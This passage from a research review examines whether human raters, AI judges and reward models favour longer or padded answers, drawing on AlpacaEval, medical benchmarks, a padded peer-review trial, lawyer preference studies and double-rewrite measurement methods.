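| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

Changing only the prompt raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70%. Both information mass and the win rate rose from concise to ordinary to detailed answers, and Hu and colleagues take this as support for their formula.

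Entropy is a poor measure of completeness because it doesn't capture whether a statement is true or whether the asker needs it. Judges may also prefer detailed answers because they look thorough, and these tests can't separate that effect from the value of the details.

### Matching answers by length

The length-matched test is called AdapAlpaca. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write five reference answers to each AlpacaEval question, one for each 200-word length band up to 1,000 words. The test compares each answer only with the reference in its own band.

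Human raters still preferred the detailed answers, but by about half as much as before. The detailed answers' lead over an even split fell from 11.6 points to 6.0, and the lead of answers that were detailed, relevant and logical fell from 16.7 to 8.9. Concise answers did better than before but still lost most of the time. The length bands may be too wide to be fair to concise answers, since a 60-word answer can be compared with a 190-word one.

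Hu and colleagues used the same test on Tülu 2, an open family of chatbots, before and after direct preference optimization. Length is in words.

| Model size | Length before and after | AlpacaEval win rate before and after | Length-matched win rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 204 → 283 | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% |
| 13 billion | 193 → 277 | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% |
| 70 billion | 184 → 267 | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% |

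Preference training lengthened the answers by about 40% and raised the win rate in both tests. The smallest model gained 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and 3.2 points, or 68% as much, with matched lengths. For the larger models, the gains with matched lengths were 79% and 84% of the gains on AlpacaEval.

Percentage points somewhat overstate how much of the gain survives, because the models start from higher win rates in the matched test. A rise from 3.6% to 8.3% more than doubles a model's wins, but a rise from 5.8% to 9.0% increases them by about 55%. Converting the win rates into score gaps with the Bradley-Terry formula gives surviving shares of about 53%, 56% and 67%. By either measure, more than half of the gain remains when length is matched, so preference training taught these models something besides writing more.

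The part of the gain that disappears when answers are matched by length may come from useful content. Matching compares a longer answer with another that is also longer and probably fuller, so it can remove the credit for useful points along with the credit for length. Statistical length control can do the same. Matching can therefore show that some of the gain doesn't depend on length, but not whether the rest was deserved.

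### When the rater defines quality

The main objection to this case is that Hu and colleagues define quality as how effective the annotator finds an answer, so the annotator prefers higher-quality answers by definition. If GPT-4 is the annotator, whatever it prefers counts as better. An experiment built on that definition can show what GPT-4 responds to, but not whether an answer is better or only judged better.

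The human ratings address part of the objection, because they show that the preference for detail isn't unique to GPT-4. Hu and colleagues recruited 25 tech industry professionals and researchers who knew about language models, and five of them judged each portion of the answers. The win rates from their judgments were within about five percentage points of GPT-4's in the ordinary test and about one in the matched test. But people and GPT-4 may share a bias, and the participants compared two answers side by side rather than checking facts or counting the points each answer made.

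The human raters chose concise answers even less often than GPT-4 did. This was also true of answers from two other chatbots. Concise answers from Llama 3 won 5.7% of comparisons judged by humans and 11.1% of those judged by GPT-4, and for Qwen1.5 the figures were 9.2% and 13.2%.

A dispute about length control also depends on the difference between preference and quality. The adjustment by Dubois and colleagues is meant to remove the effect of length, so its results should differ from raw votes. Hu and colleagues nonetheless count it as a failure that the adjustment raises the win rate of GPT-4's concise answers to 35.2%, far above the 10.8% from human raters. The human votes are the better standard only if people were right to want the longer answers, which we can't tell from either win rate.

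### Training on long examples

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on only the 1,000 examples with the longest answers in Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions with example answers. They compared it with models trained on all of Alpaca or on smaller sets that others had selected for quality.

Human evaluators, whom they told to ignore length, preferred the model trained on long examples to the one trained on all 52,000 in 71% of 425 comparisons. People may not be able to follow such an instruction, so several other checks matter more:

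- GPT-4 preferred the model to one trained on LIMA, a hand-picked set of 1,000 examples, in 46% of cases and preferred the LIMA model in 28%, although both wrote answers of similar length.
- With a different base model, Mistral, the researchers used prompts to bring the lengths close together. The model trained on long examples still won, at 184 tokens against 197 for the model trained on all of Alpaca.
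- Raising the limit on answer length made one of their best models write over a third more, but its AlpacaEval win rate barely moved, from 7.88% to 7.83%.
- As training of one model went on, its answers became shorter after an early stage while its win rate kept rising.

These results make it unlikely that the model won just by writing more. They fit the idea that long examples teach a model to organize an answer and develop its points, though they don't show that the model's answers contained more of what the asker needed.

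The researchers also tested the models on benchmarks with fixed correct answers. The base model averaged 53.1%, and training on the longest Alpaca examples added about one point. Training on LIMA raised the average to 55.9%. When GPT-3.5 Turbo first rewrote the long Alpaca examples to improve their style and detail, the average reached 56.4%. The quality of the examples made more difference than their length. These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, largely through multiple-choice questions, so they can rule out a loss of accuracy but can't measure how complete a written answer is.

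### Counting points in medical answers

Medical benchmarks come closer to measuring completeness, because physicians write down in advance what a good answer should contain. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues asked two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. An automated grader checked each answer against the physicians' criteria. On a sample of cases, its judgments matched those of the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of the criteria.

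Detailed answers were three to four times as long as concise ones and met more criteria. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose by 0.058 for every 1,000 characters. The median DeepSeek answer grew by about 1,400 characters, which at that rate would raise the score by about 0.08. The answers were in Chinese, in which 1,000 characters can express far more than in English. Answers with a safety-critical error scored zero, so the gain already accounts for the most serious mistakes.

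This is good evidence that asking for brevity leads chatbots to leave out some content. But some criteria required an answer to name the guideline behind its conclusion, which the prompts hadn't asked for. A clinician checking the advice would find the guideline's name useful, but other readers may not. Since the prompts changed both length and content, the slope doesn't measure the value of length alone.

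The gain from longer answers may be concentrated among very short ones. *MDIA* (2026) gives results for 525 answers on HealthBench Professional, a medical test from OpenAI. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, those between 2,000 and 3,000 averaged 0.68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 0.71. The shortest answers often left out required content, but average scores rose little beyond 3,000 characters. These averages cover different questions, so part of the pattern may reflect which questions drew short answers.

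OpenAI's scoring treats some of the benefit of length as undeserved. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c(\ell - 2000)$$

Here $s$ is the score on the criteria, from 0 to 1, and $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters. With $c$ at 0.0000294, an answer loses about 3 points out of 100 for each 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. An answer shorter than 2,000 characters gets a bonus.

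The deduction is large enough to change which model comes out ahead. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6-sol by 67.9 to 62.4 before the deduction and trailed by 57.8 to 59.1 after it. Judging from the deductions, Claude's answers averaged about 5,500 characters, against 3,100 for GPT-5.6-sol. Claude's answers met more of the criteria, so they were more complete by the test's standard. But the formula deducts the same amount for every extra character, whether it belongs to a warning the patient needs or to a repeated sentence.

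Criteria of this kind mostly reward what an answer includes, so they can miss the harm extra text does. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes a small test of that harm. A chatbot answered 50 questions from supplied passages in one short sentence, normally, or in detail with supporting facts. Longer answers were less faithful, meaning that less of their content was supported by the passages. The link was strongest on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension benchmark whose questions usually need only a phrase.

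After a statistical adjustment for length, the detailed answers scored higher for faithfulness than the short ones (0.82 against 0.71), reversing the unadjusted order. But the three prompts differed only in the length they asked for, so the adjustment removes most of what the experiment changed. The unadjusted scores, which were lower for the detailed answers, are a better guide to what users get when they ask for detail.

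### Forcing chatbots to be brief

If extra words carry needed content, a chatbot told to be brief should give worse answers. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on questions in English, French and Spanish, some based on satire or misinformation. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election, though no country had such a plan. The researchers gave each model either a neutral instruction or one to answer briefly.

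When the models were told to be brief, their resistance to misinformation fell by up to 20%, and the drop was statistically significant for 11 of the 17. Answering the question above directly means naming a country, which accepts the false premise. A correct reply has to reject the premise and perhaps explain why, but it can still be short, since "there is no such plan" is only five words. So the instruction may have led the models to answer the question as posed, rather than left them too little room to correct it. Three AI judges decided which answers were correct by comparing them with reference material, and the researchers reviewed a sample by hand. Unlike a win rate, this measures whether the answer was right.

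Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found the opposite on a different kind of task. Hakim gave 31 models 1,485 problems with known answers and picked out the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Limiting answers to those problems to 50 words for maths and 10 for reading comprehension raised the large models' accuracy by 26 points, from a baseline of 40%. Hakim argues that large models elaborate too much and make errors as a result.

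The selection of problems weakens this result. Hakim tested brevity only on problems that the large models tended to get wrong, and left out the other 1,370. Almost any change of prompt might have fixed some of the chosen problems. Each problem also has a single correct answer, so the limit mostly removed reasoning steps rather than points the asker needed. Even on these problems, brevity didn't always help. On BoolQ, where a model has to combine information from several sentences of a passage, the limit didn't narrow the gap between large and small models. Asking for the bare answer with no reasoning lowered accuracy for both sizes.

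## Do people rate text higher when only padding is added?

People rated padded text higher in the best experiment on this question, although the texts were peer reviews of scientific papers rather than chatbot answers. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, gave some people a review and others the same review with useless text added. This is the comparison between answers C and A in the visa example. Few researchers have done the same with chatbot answers, and the closest studies changed the content along with the length.

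### A trial with padded peer reviews

Before a scientific conference accepts a paper, other researchers review it. At NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, the review form has text boxes for a summary, strengths and weaknesses, and questions, along with multiple-choice ratings of things like soundness and presentation. Goldberg and colleagues chose ten papers from the 2022 conference and picked one review of each at random. They then lengthened each review by hand, taking care not to improve it:

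- They turned the heading of a text box into an opening sentence.
- They repeated the summary in other boxes.
- They wrote out the multiple-choice questions in words.
- They copied in the paper's abstract.

The reviews grew from an average of 268 words to 755.

The evaluators were 458 researchers who had been reviewers or meta-reviewers (who oversee the reviews) for the same conference but hadn't handled the paper whose review they rated. Each received one paper with either the original or the padded version of its review, chosen at random. They rated the review's overall quality on a 7-point scale and four specific qualities on a 5-point scale. Nobody told them that the experiment was about length.

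The original reviews scored 3.73 on average and the padded ones 4.29. Padding also raised the ratings of all four specific qualities:

| Quality rated | Rise in average score | Chance that the padded version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (7-point scale) | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Covers all the required aspects | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Supports its evaluations well | 0.31 | 0.59 |
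| Understands the paper | 0.25 | 0.57 |

To get the last column, Goldberg and colleagues paired every score for a padded review with every score for the original version of the same review. They counted how often the padded version scored higher, with a tie counting as half:

$$\tau = \frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{s \in S_p}\sum_{\ell \in L_p}\left(\mathbf{1}[\ell > s] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[\ell = s]\right)}{\sum_p |S_p|\,|L_p|}$$

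Here $S_p$ and $L_p$ are the sets of scores for the original and padded versions of review $p$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose three people give the original 2, 4 and 5, and three others give the padded version 3, 4 and 6. The 3 is higher than one of the original's scores, the 4 is higher than one and ties with another, and the 6 is higher than all three. Counting the tie as half, the total is 1 + 1.5 + 3 = 5.5, which divided by the nine possible pairs is 0.61.

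A value of 0.5 would mean that padding made no difference. The trial's value was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.69, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. No evaluator saw both versions, so each pair compares two people's scores, and some people are stricter than others. The 0.64 therefore doesn't mean that 64% of evaluators preferred the padded version.

The effect of padding was moderate. In the same study, authors rated reviews that recommended accepting their paper 1.41 points higher than comparable reviews that recommended rejecting it, and padding had about 40% as much effect. It raised the ratings given by reviewers by 0.58 points and those given by meta-reviewers by 0.39, but there were too few meta-reviewers (124) to tell whether padding affected them less.

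### Could the padding have helped anyone?

Coverage ratings rose the most, although padding should not affect coverage. A review that overlooks a flaw in the paper's experiments still overlooks it after someone pastes in the abstract. Evaluators may have taken length as a sign of thoroughness.

But the padding is also easiest to defend on coverage. The review form includes a summary, and if the reviewer wrote a thin one, a copied abstract adds accurate information. It is harder to name a reader who would benefit. The paper's authors wrote the abstract, and the evaluators had the paper in front of them. A meta-reviewer handling a dozen papers might find the reminder useful. A copied abstract would be most useful to someone reading the review without the paper, but the trial had no such readers.

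This excuse doesn't apply to the other criteria. Repetition and copying do nothing to support a reviewer's judgements, yet evaluators rated the padded reviews as better supported. They also rated them as more constructive, though the padding contained no new advice for the authors. These rises were smaller than the one in coverage, but they are better evidence that the evaluators were mistaken. One likely cause is a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the ratings of particular qualities.

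*Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed votes on chatbot answers, to which voters could attach tags such as "complete" or "superficial". Voters tagged the same text as complete about 23 percentage points less often when a stored copy appeared all at once than when the text unfolded on the screen as the chatbot wrote it. The experiment varied presentation rather than length, but it is another reason not to treat a rater's sense of completeness as a count of the points in an answer.

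### From reviews to chatbot answers

Goldberg and colleagues' evaluators were volunteers with relevant expertise, and they could check the review against the paper. Paid raters of chatbot answers often have neither the expertise nor a source to check against, so padding might fool them more easily. On the other hand, nothing depended on the evaluators' scores, which is usually true of chatbot raters' scores too, and Goldberg and colleagues suggest that people might try harder if their ratings had consequences.

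The study used many evaluators but only ten reviews. The confidence interval accounts for chance in who rated which version, but not for the choice of reviews, so ten other reviews or a different style of padding could have given a noticeably different result.

The padding was also heavy, at nearly 500 words per review. We can roughly estimate the effect of less padding by treating 0.64 as if it were a win rate in the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives a gap of 0.58 between the padded and original versions. If the gap depends on the number of words added, visa answer C, with its 150 words of filler, would beat A about 54% of the time. If it depends on the proportional increase in length, C would win about 62% of the time, because it is two and a half times as long as A. The trial used only one amount of padding per review, so we can't tell which estimate is closer.

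Both estimates assume that separate scores predict side-by-side choices, which may not be true. Chatbot raters usually see two answers together, which makes it easier to notice when the longer one adds nothing. Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues (2017), in *Concreteness and abstraction in everyday explanation*, ran a similar side-by-side test with human-written explanations. They showed 61 people three explanations of a landslide on one screen, and another 61 people three explanations of a poor strawberry harvest. One version was vague ("steep slope"), one was exact ("37 degree slope"), and one was exact and included three irrelevant facts, such as the hill's distance from a festival site.

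People gave the two exact versions similar ratings and the vague one a lower rating. They recognized that the extra facts had almost nothing to do with the cause, but adding them neither raised nor lowered ratings when people could compare the versions directly. However, the additions were only 16 words in the landslide explanation and six in the strawberry one, too few to seem like a sign of hard work.

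The type of padding may matter as much as the amount. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes an experiment in which Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. The additions raised non-experts' ratings, especially of bad explanations, although experts thought they made the good explanations worse. Irrelevant facts about the brain look more scientific than, for example, the colour of a strawberry flower. Chatbot padding could resemble either kind, depending on whether it is technical background or obvious filler.

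### Chatbot answers with planted errors

Most direct tests of padding in chatbot answers use AI judges, as Soumik's did, though *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also collected human votes on wordier rewrites. Other human evidence comes from comparing models' unedited answers. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), for example, people judging answers in several languages slightly favoured the longer one, but the longer answers may also have contained more information.

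Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, varied length and correctness separately. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, half about 100 words long and half about 50. At each length, one version was correct and the other five each had one kind of flaw: a minor factual error, several minor factual errors, several major factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. One of the flawed answers, about coping with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and a made-up mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited any that didn't match the intended length or type.

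They then recruited 377 crowd workers in the United States to compare pairs of answers. The workers could choose a winner or call a tie, and had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting. A second group of 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged 200 of the 5,280 pairs. These people needed a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so their expertise was in English rather than in the subjects of the questions.

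The results are Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every competitor starts at the same number, here 1,000, and gains or loses points after each match. A competitor with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of matches against the other, counting a tie as half a win.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
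| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

Crowd workers rated a half-length correct answer 121 points below a full-length correct one, but rated a full-length answer with several major errors only 66 points below it. They therefore favored the long answer with errors over the short correct one, with an expected score of 58%. The experts favored the short correct answer, and their ratings imply an expected score of 69% for it.

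The crowd workers' choice was clearly wrong, but length may not be the main reason. They gave answers with several major errors almost the same rating as answers with several minor ones (1025 and 1032), so they apparently did little checking. A reader who misses the errors in a 100-word answer can reasonably prefer it to one with half as much advice. The long correct answers may also have deserved their lead over the short correct ones, because they gave more advice.

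In a second round of ratings, which gives better evidence of bias, Wu and Aji asked people to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. The long and short correct answers had no factual errors, so they should have tied on accuracy, but the crowd workers rated the long ones 93 points higher and the experts rated them 140 points higher. This looks like the halo effect in the peer reviews, where more text made the reviewer's judgements seem better supported. The experts' figures are rough because they judged few pairs.

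Longer explanations don't necessarily make errors easier to spot. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 people 15 AI-written explanations of reasoning problems. Seven of the explanations ended in a wrong conclusion. The estimated chance of catching a wrong one was 25% for short explanations, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. But this pattern could easily come from the problems themselves, because the different lengths belonged to different problems and each length had only two or three wrong explanations.

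### Lawyers and longer drafts

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger model and better-qualified raters. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30 legal tasks, such as drafting interview questions for a client, with instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. Practising lawyers preferred the version meant to be better in 67% of comparisons. That version was also longer in 99% of comparisons, so the lawyers could have been responding to quality, length or both.

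To find out, Yang and colleagues reversed the difference in length. They kept each excellent draft and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one, with a target length of

$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

where $w_E$ and $w_B$ are the original lengths of the excellent and weaker drafts. If the excellent draft had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new weaker draft would have about 2,000. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again with the new drafts. They had preferred the excellent draft 70.3% of the time, and now they did so only 43.7% of the time.

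Yang and colleagues split the original preference into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ that goes with everything else:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving these gives 13.3 percentage points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$. By this estimate, length accounts for about 66% of the excellent drafts' original lead. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only twelve lawyers, with a 95% interval from about 43% to 94%.

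The calculation assumes that rewriting the weaker draft changed only its length. That is doubtful, because Claude wrote a new draft rather than padding the old one. With twice the space, it may have covered issues it had left out before, which could give a lawyer good reason to prefer the new draft. Yang and colleagues accept this and don't claim to have separated length bias from real quality. The experiment does show that even professionals' preferences between drafts in their own field can reverse when the weaker draft becomes the longer one.

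The original comparisons also suggest that how much the drafts differed in length may not matter much. Lawyers chose the better draft 64% of the time when the gap was at most 337 words, and 66% when it was more than about 960. If they were responding mainly to which draft was longer, a modest amount of padding might work nearly as well as a lot. But the drafts also differed in quality, so this is weak evidence.

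### Raters who mark long texts down

More text can also lower a rating. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) asked 84 trainee teachers to rate English essays by German and Swiss students. They chose the essays so that the short, medium and long groups had the same mix of scores from professional raters. On a scale from 0 to 5, the trainees gave the short essays an average of 3.11, the medium ones 2.78 and the long ones 2.70. Most of the difference came from weak essays, which averaged 2.33 when short and 1.49 when long.

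This doesn't prove that the trainees were biased against length, because the professional scores may have been too generous to long essays. In a larger sample, length explained an extra 24% of the variation in those scores after the researchers accounted for students' English proficiency and other background differences. If the professionals gave too much credit for length, a long essay was worse than a short one with the same score, and the trainees were right to mark it down.

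Fleckenstein and colleagues also suggest that the trainees saw writing in a foreign language as mainly a matter of avoiding mistakes, and a longer essay usually contains more of them. Extra text would then count against a weak writer. Wu and Aji's crowd workers took off few points for even serious errors, so mistakes in a long answer would have lowered its score much less.

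## Do AI judges and reward models reward padding more than people do?

Reward models favored padding more than paid raters did in the most direct comparison so far, in which both judged the same pairs of short and wordy answers. The results for AI judges have changed over time. Two of the three that researchers tested in 2023 almost always preferred an answer padded with a repeated list, whereas leading judges of 2026 tend to score padded answers lower.

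### Repeated lists

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues ran an early test of whether AI judges reward padding. They took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 reword each list without adding any information. They then inserted the reworded list above the original, so a five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer.

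GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%). GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). All three judges called a tie when given two identical answers, so the two weaker ones could recognize an exact copy but apparently counted reworded points as new.

GPT-4's result fits the copy-and-paste test by Hu and colleagues, in which GPT-4 usually rejected an answer pasted three times in a row. But no people judged the 23 pairs, so the results show that the AI judges differed greatly from each other, not whether they differed from people.

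Even a small AI judge can mostly avoid choosing answers padded with exact repetition, at least in English. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) added repeated sentences to ten good answers in each of four languages. A compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made 40 comparisons per language between padded answers and originals. It chose the padded answer 3 times in English, 7 times each in Arabic and Swahili, and 10 times in Hindi. Ten source answers per language are too few to rank the languages, but a developer who checks a judge only in English could miss a weakness in other languages.

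### The same pairs for models and people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* collected human votes on the same pairs of answers that it gave to models. It started with 100 real questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from anonymous chatbots. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to be longer, and then rewrote the long version to be shorter. It was told to change nothing else each time. The test compared the long version with the final short one.

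Four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, scored both versions. Three paid raters in the United States or Britain also judged each pair and had to explain their choice. All the raters had passed a qualifying test for AI tasks.

The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time. After excluding ties and three-way splits, the majority of raters preferred it in only 30 of 89 pairs (33.7%). The gap is 26 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 12 to 40.

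Majority voting makes the raters' preference look stronger than it was. Suppose every rater has the same chance $p$ of choosing the longer version. The chance that at least two out of three choose it is

$$p^2(3-2p)$$

which is about 34% when $p$ is 39%. A single rater would then choose the longer version about 39% of the time, and the fairer gap is around 21 points.

The raters also disagreed a lot. Their reported agreement rate was 71.9%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. All three therefore agreed on only about one pair in six, fewer than the one in four expected if they had tossed coins. The overall lean towards shorter answers is too strong to be luck, but the majority verdict on any single pair means little.

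Retraining the reward models only partly worked, perhaps because the raters' verdicts are mostly noise, which no model could learn to match. The researchers added 1,000 training pairs in which the losing answer had been lengthened. The models' preference for longer versions fell by 15 points, to about 45%, but their disagreement with the raters on individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points, which could easily be chance.

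The pairs weren't perfectly matched for content. In the paper's example, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, and the wordy one also mentions jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day. Some readers would find that useful, so the raters weren't necessarily right to prefer the short versions. But the models and the raters read the same text, so the comparison between them holds even if some of the padding was useful.

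Three AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also disagreed with the human raters. The disagreements were largest for length and vagueness, two of the five features studied. The paper's main correlations with preference, −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, are averages across all five features, including jargon and flattery, so they don't measure length bias alone.

The source of the reward models' preference for longer answers is unclear. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from their training data, length had about the same relationship with human choices as in the rewritten pairs, where people leaned towards the shorter version. The researchers think reward models can turn slight patterns in their training data into strong preferences.

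The evaluators in the peer-review trial never saw the two versions side by side, so the trial's result doesn't necessarily conflict with the raters' dislike of wordiness.

### Why Reber and colleagues rewrite twice

The second rewrite in these pairs comes from RATE, Reber and colleagues' method for cancelling out a rewriter's accidental changes. To show why one rewrite misleads, they used film reviews and a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Those two scores make it look as if starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites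 therefore correctly shows that starting with a vowel has no effect.

The same reasoning works for length. Suppose the score is the sum of two parts. One part, $f$, depends on length and on everything that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic. The other, $g$, depends on things the rewriter may change by accident, such as typos and layout. Let $y_0$ be a short original, $y_1$ its lengthened version and $y_2$ the result of shortening $y_1$, and let $e_0$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ be their accidental features. A single rewrite measures

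$$R(y_1)-R(y_0)=\left[f(\text{long})-f(\text{short})\right]+\left[g(e_1)-g(e_0)\right]$$

and two rewrites measure

$$R(y_1)-R(y_2)=\left[f(\text{long})-f(\text{short})\right]+\left[g(e_1)-g(e_2)\right]$$

In the first equation, the last bracket is the value of GPT-4o's tidying, which is unrelated to length. In the second, GPT-4o has tidied both versions, so the last bracket averages to zero over many answers. If an answer starts out long, GPT-4o shortens it first and then lengthens it.

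The proof needs two assumptions:

1. The accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it lengthens an answer as when it shortens one.
2. The two parts of the score simply add up. This fails if, for example, a typo costs more in a long answer than in a short one.

The first assumption is doubtful for length. A model that has to lengthen an answer may add facts, and one that has to shorten it may drop some. The method would then count the value of those facts as an effect of length and overestimate length bias. Reber and colleagues tested the method on length using a model that rates only how positive a review is, so length shouldn't affect its scores. The estimated effect of length stayed near zero even when they selected reviews so that the long ones were mostly positive. But added facts wouldn't affect those scores either, so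 this test can't rule out the problem.

Eight randomly chosen examples from the paper's appendix show how much the second rewrite can change. They are forum explanations, half of them long and half short, with scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. Averaging those scores gives three estimates of how much longer text raises the score:

| Comparison | Average advantage of longer text |
|---|---|
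| Long originals against short originals | 0.014 |
| One rewrite against the original | 0.019 |
| First rewrite against second rewrite | 0.002 |

Eight answers are far too few to measure the effect, but one of them shows how lengthening an answer can raise its score through changes other than length. A list of the advantages of solid-state drives, full of abbreviations, scored 0.134. Lengthening it raised the score to 0.174, and shortening it again lowered the score only to 0.163, so about three quarters of the gain remained. A test that compared only the original and lengthened versions would have attributed the whole gain to length. The final version had better layout than the original and kept some of the added explanation, such as that small drives suit compact devices.

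Results like these lead Reber and colleagues to suspect that length bias is mainly an artefact. They also examined a reward model that the company NCSOFT had retrained partly to remove its length bias. The improvement was smaller when measured with RATE than with plain averages, and the retraining may also have taught the model to penalize complex answers.

RATE sorts answers only into longer and shorter, so its two rewrites may differ by fewer words than the long and short answers in a dataset do. That could partly explain the small effect, even if each extra word affects the score just as much in both comparisons.

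More importantly, testing whether reward models favor padding more than people do requires comparing them with people, not with zero effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used the same double rewriting, and its reward models still chose the longer version 60% of the time. That is modestly above the 50% expected from a model with no length bias, which fits Reber and colleagues' finding of a small effect. But the human raters chose the longer version much less than half the time. So the effect can be small, as Reber and colleagues found, and reward models can still favor padding more than people do.

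### Ordinary answers

Outside such experiments, people usually prefer the longer answer. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected 2,205 pairs of unedited chatbot answers in seven languages. Paid annotators spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair and checked facts when they needed to. The annotators and twelve AI judges all judged relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality.

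On average, people chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time and the AI judges chose it 64.9%. Ten of the twelve judges favoured longer answers more than people did. On overall quality, judges and people hardly differed when the two answers were within 25% of each other in length, but the judges chose the longer answer 9.1 percentage points more often than people did when it was at least twice as long as the other.

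The long answers in these pairs may well have been better, so neither 60% nor 65% measures bias. The gap between judges and people is more informative because both read the same answers. If judges were crediting useful content that people had overlooked, the gap should be large for relevance, which the annotators defined as completing the user's request. The relevance gap was only 1.4 points. The largest gap, 6.5 points, was for naturalness, meaning which answer seemed more human.

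The judges chose longer answers more often than people did in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, by 7.5 to 8.9 points, but slightly less often in Hindi and Yoruba. The Hindi and Yoruba differences almost disappeared when Mikhailov and colleagues left out the three weakest judges. Only one annotator labelled each pair, though a second person reviewed the labels, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

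### How the prompt changes a judge

The same judge can like or dislike padding depending on its instructions. Soumik had each of the five judges from the expanded-answer test work under several prompts. One asked for a verdict with brief reasons. Another asked for step-by-step analysis first. A third combined that analysis with scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and called a tie if swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict. Positive numbers mean that the judge leaned towards the longer text:

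| Judge | Plain prompt | Analysis first | Analysis and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

GPT-4o and Claude seemed unaffected by padding under the plain prompt. Under the other prompts, padding clearly affected GPT-4o's judgments, and Claude's shifted in the same direction by about as much. This may be because a judge that has to list the merits of two equally good answers will find more to list in the longer one.

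On another set of questions, the third prompt also raised Claude's agreement with human votes from 58% to 69.5%. So a prompt that makes a judge agree more with people can also make it reward padding more, and a developer who tunes a judge only to match human votes might not notice the increase.

With 50 pairs and few ties, chance alone can move these scores by almost 0.3 in either direction. Claude's −0.12 could easily be due to chance, but Llama's +0.44 is unlikely to be. The test with truncated answers used half as many pairs, so its scores are even less precise.

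Of the 50 expansions meant to add padding, 16 were shorter than the original answers. Soumik kept these pairs and counted whichever text was longer as the long answer. In those 16 pairs, a judge that chose the longer text was choosing the original, so about a third of the pairs don't test for a preference for padding.

A summary passage in the paper also states that all five judges preferred the shorter version, which contradicts the results above. That claim seems to be left over from an earlier calculation that confused an answer's position with its length. The table has the corrected scores.

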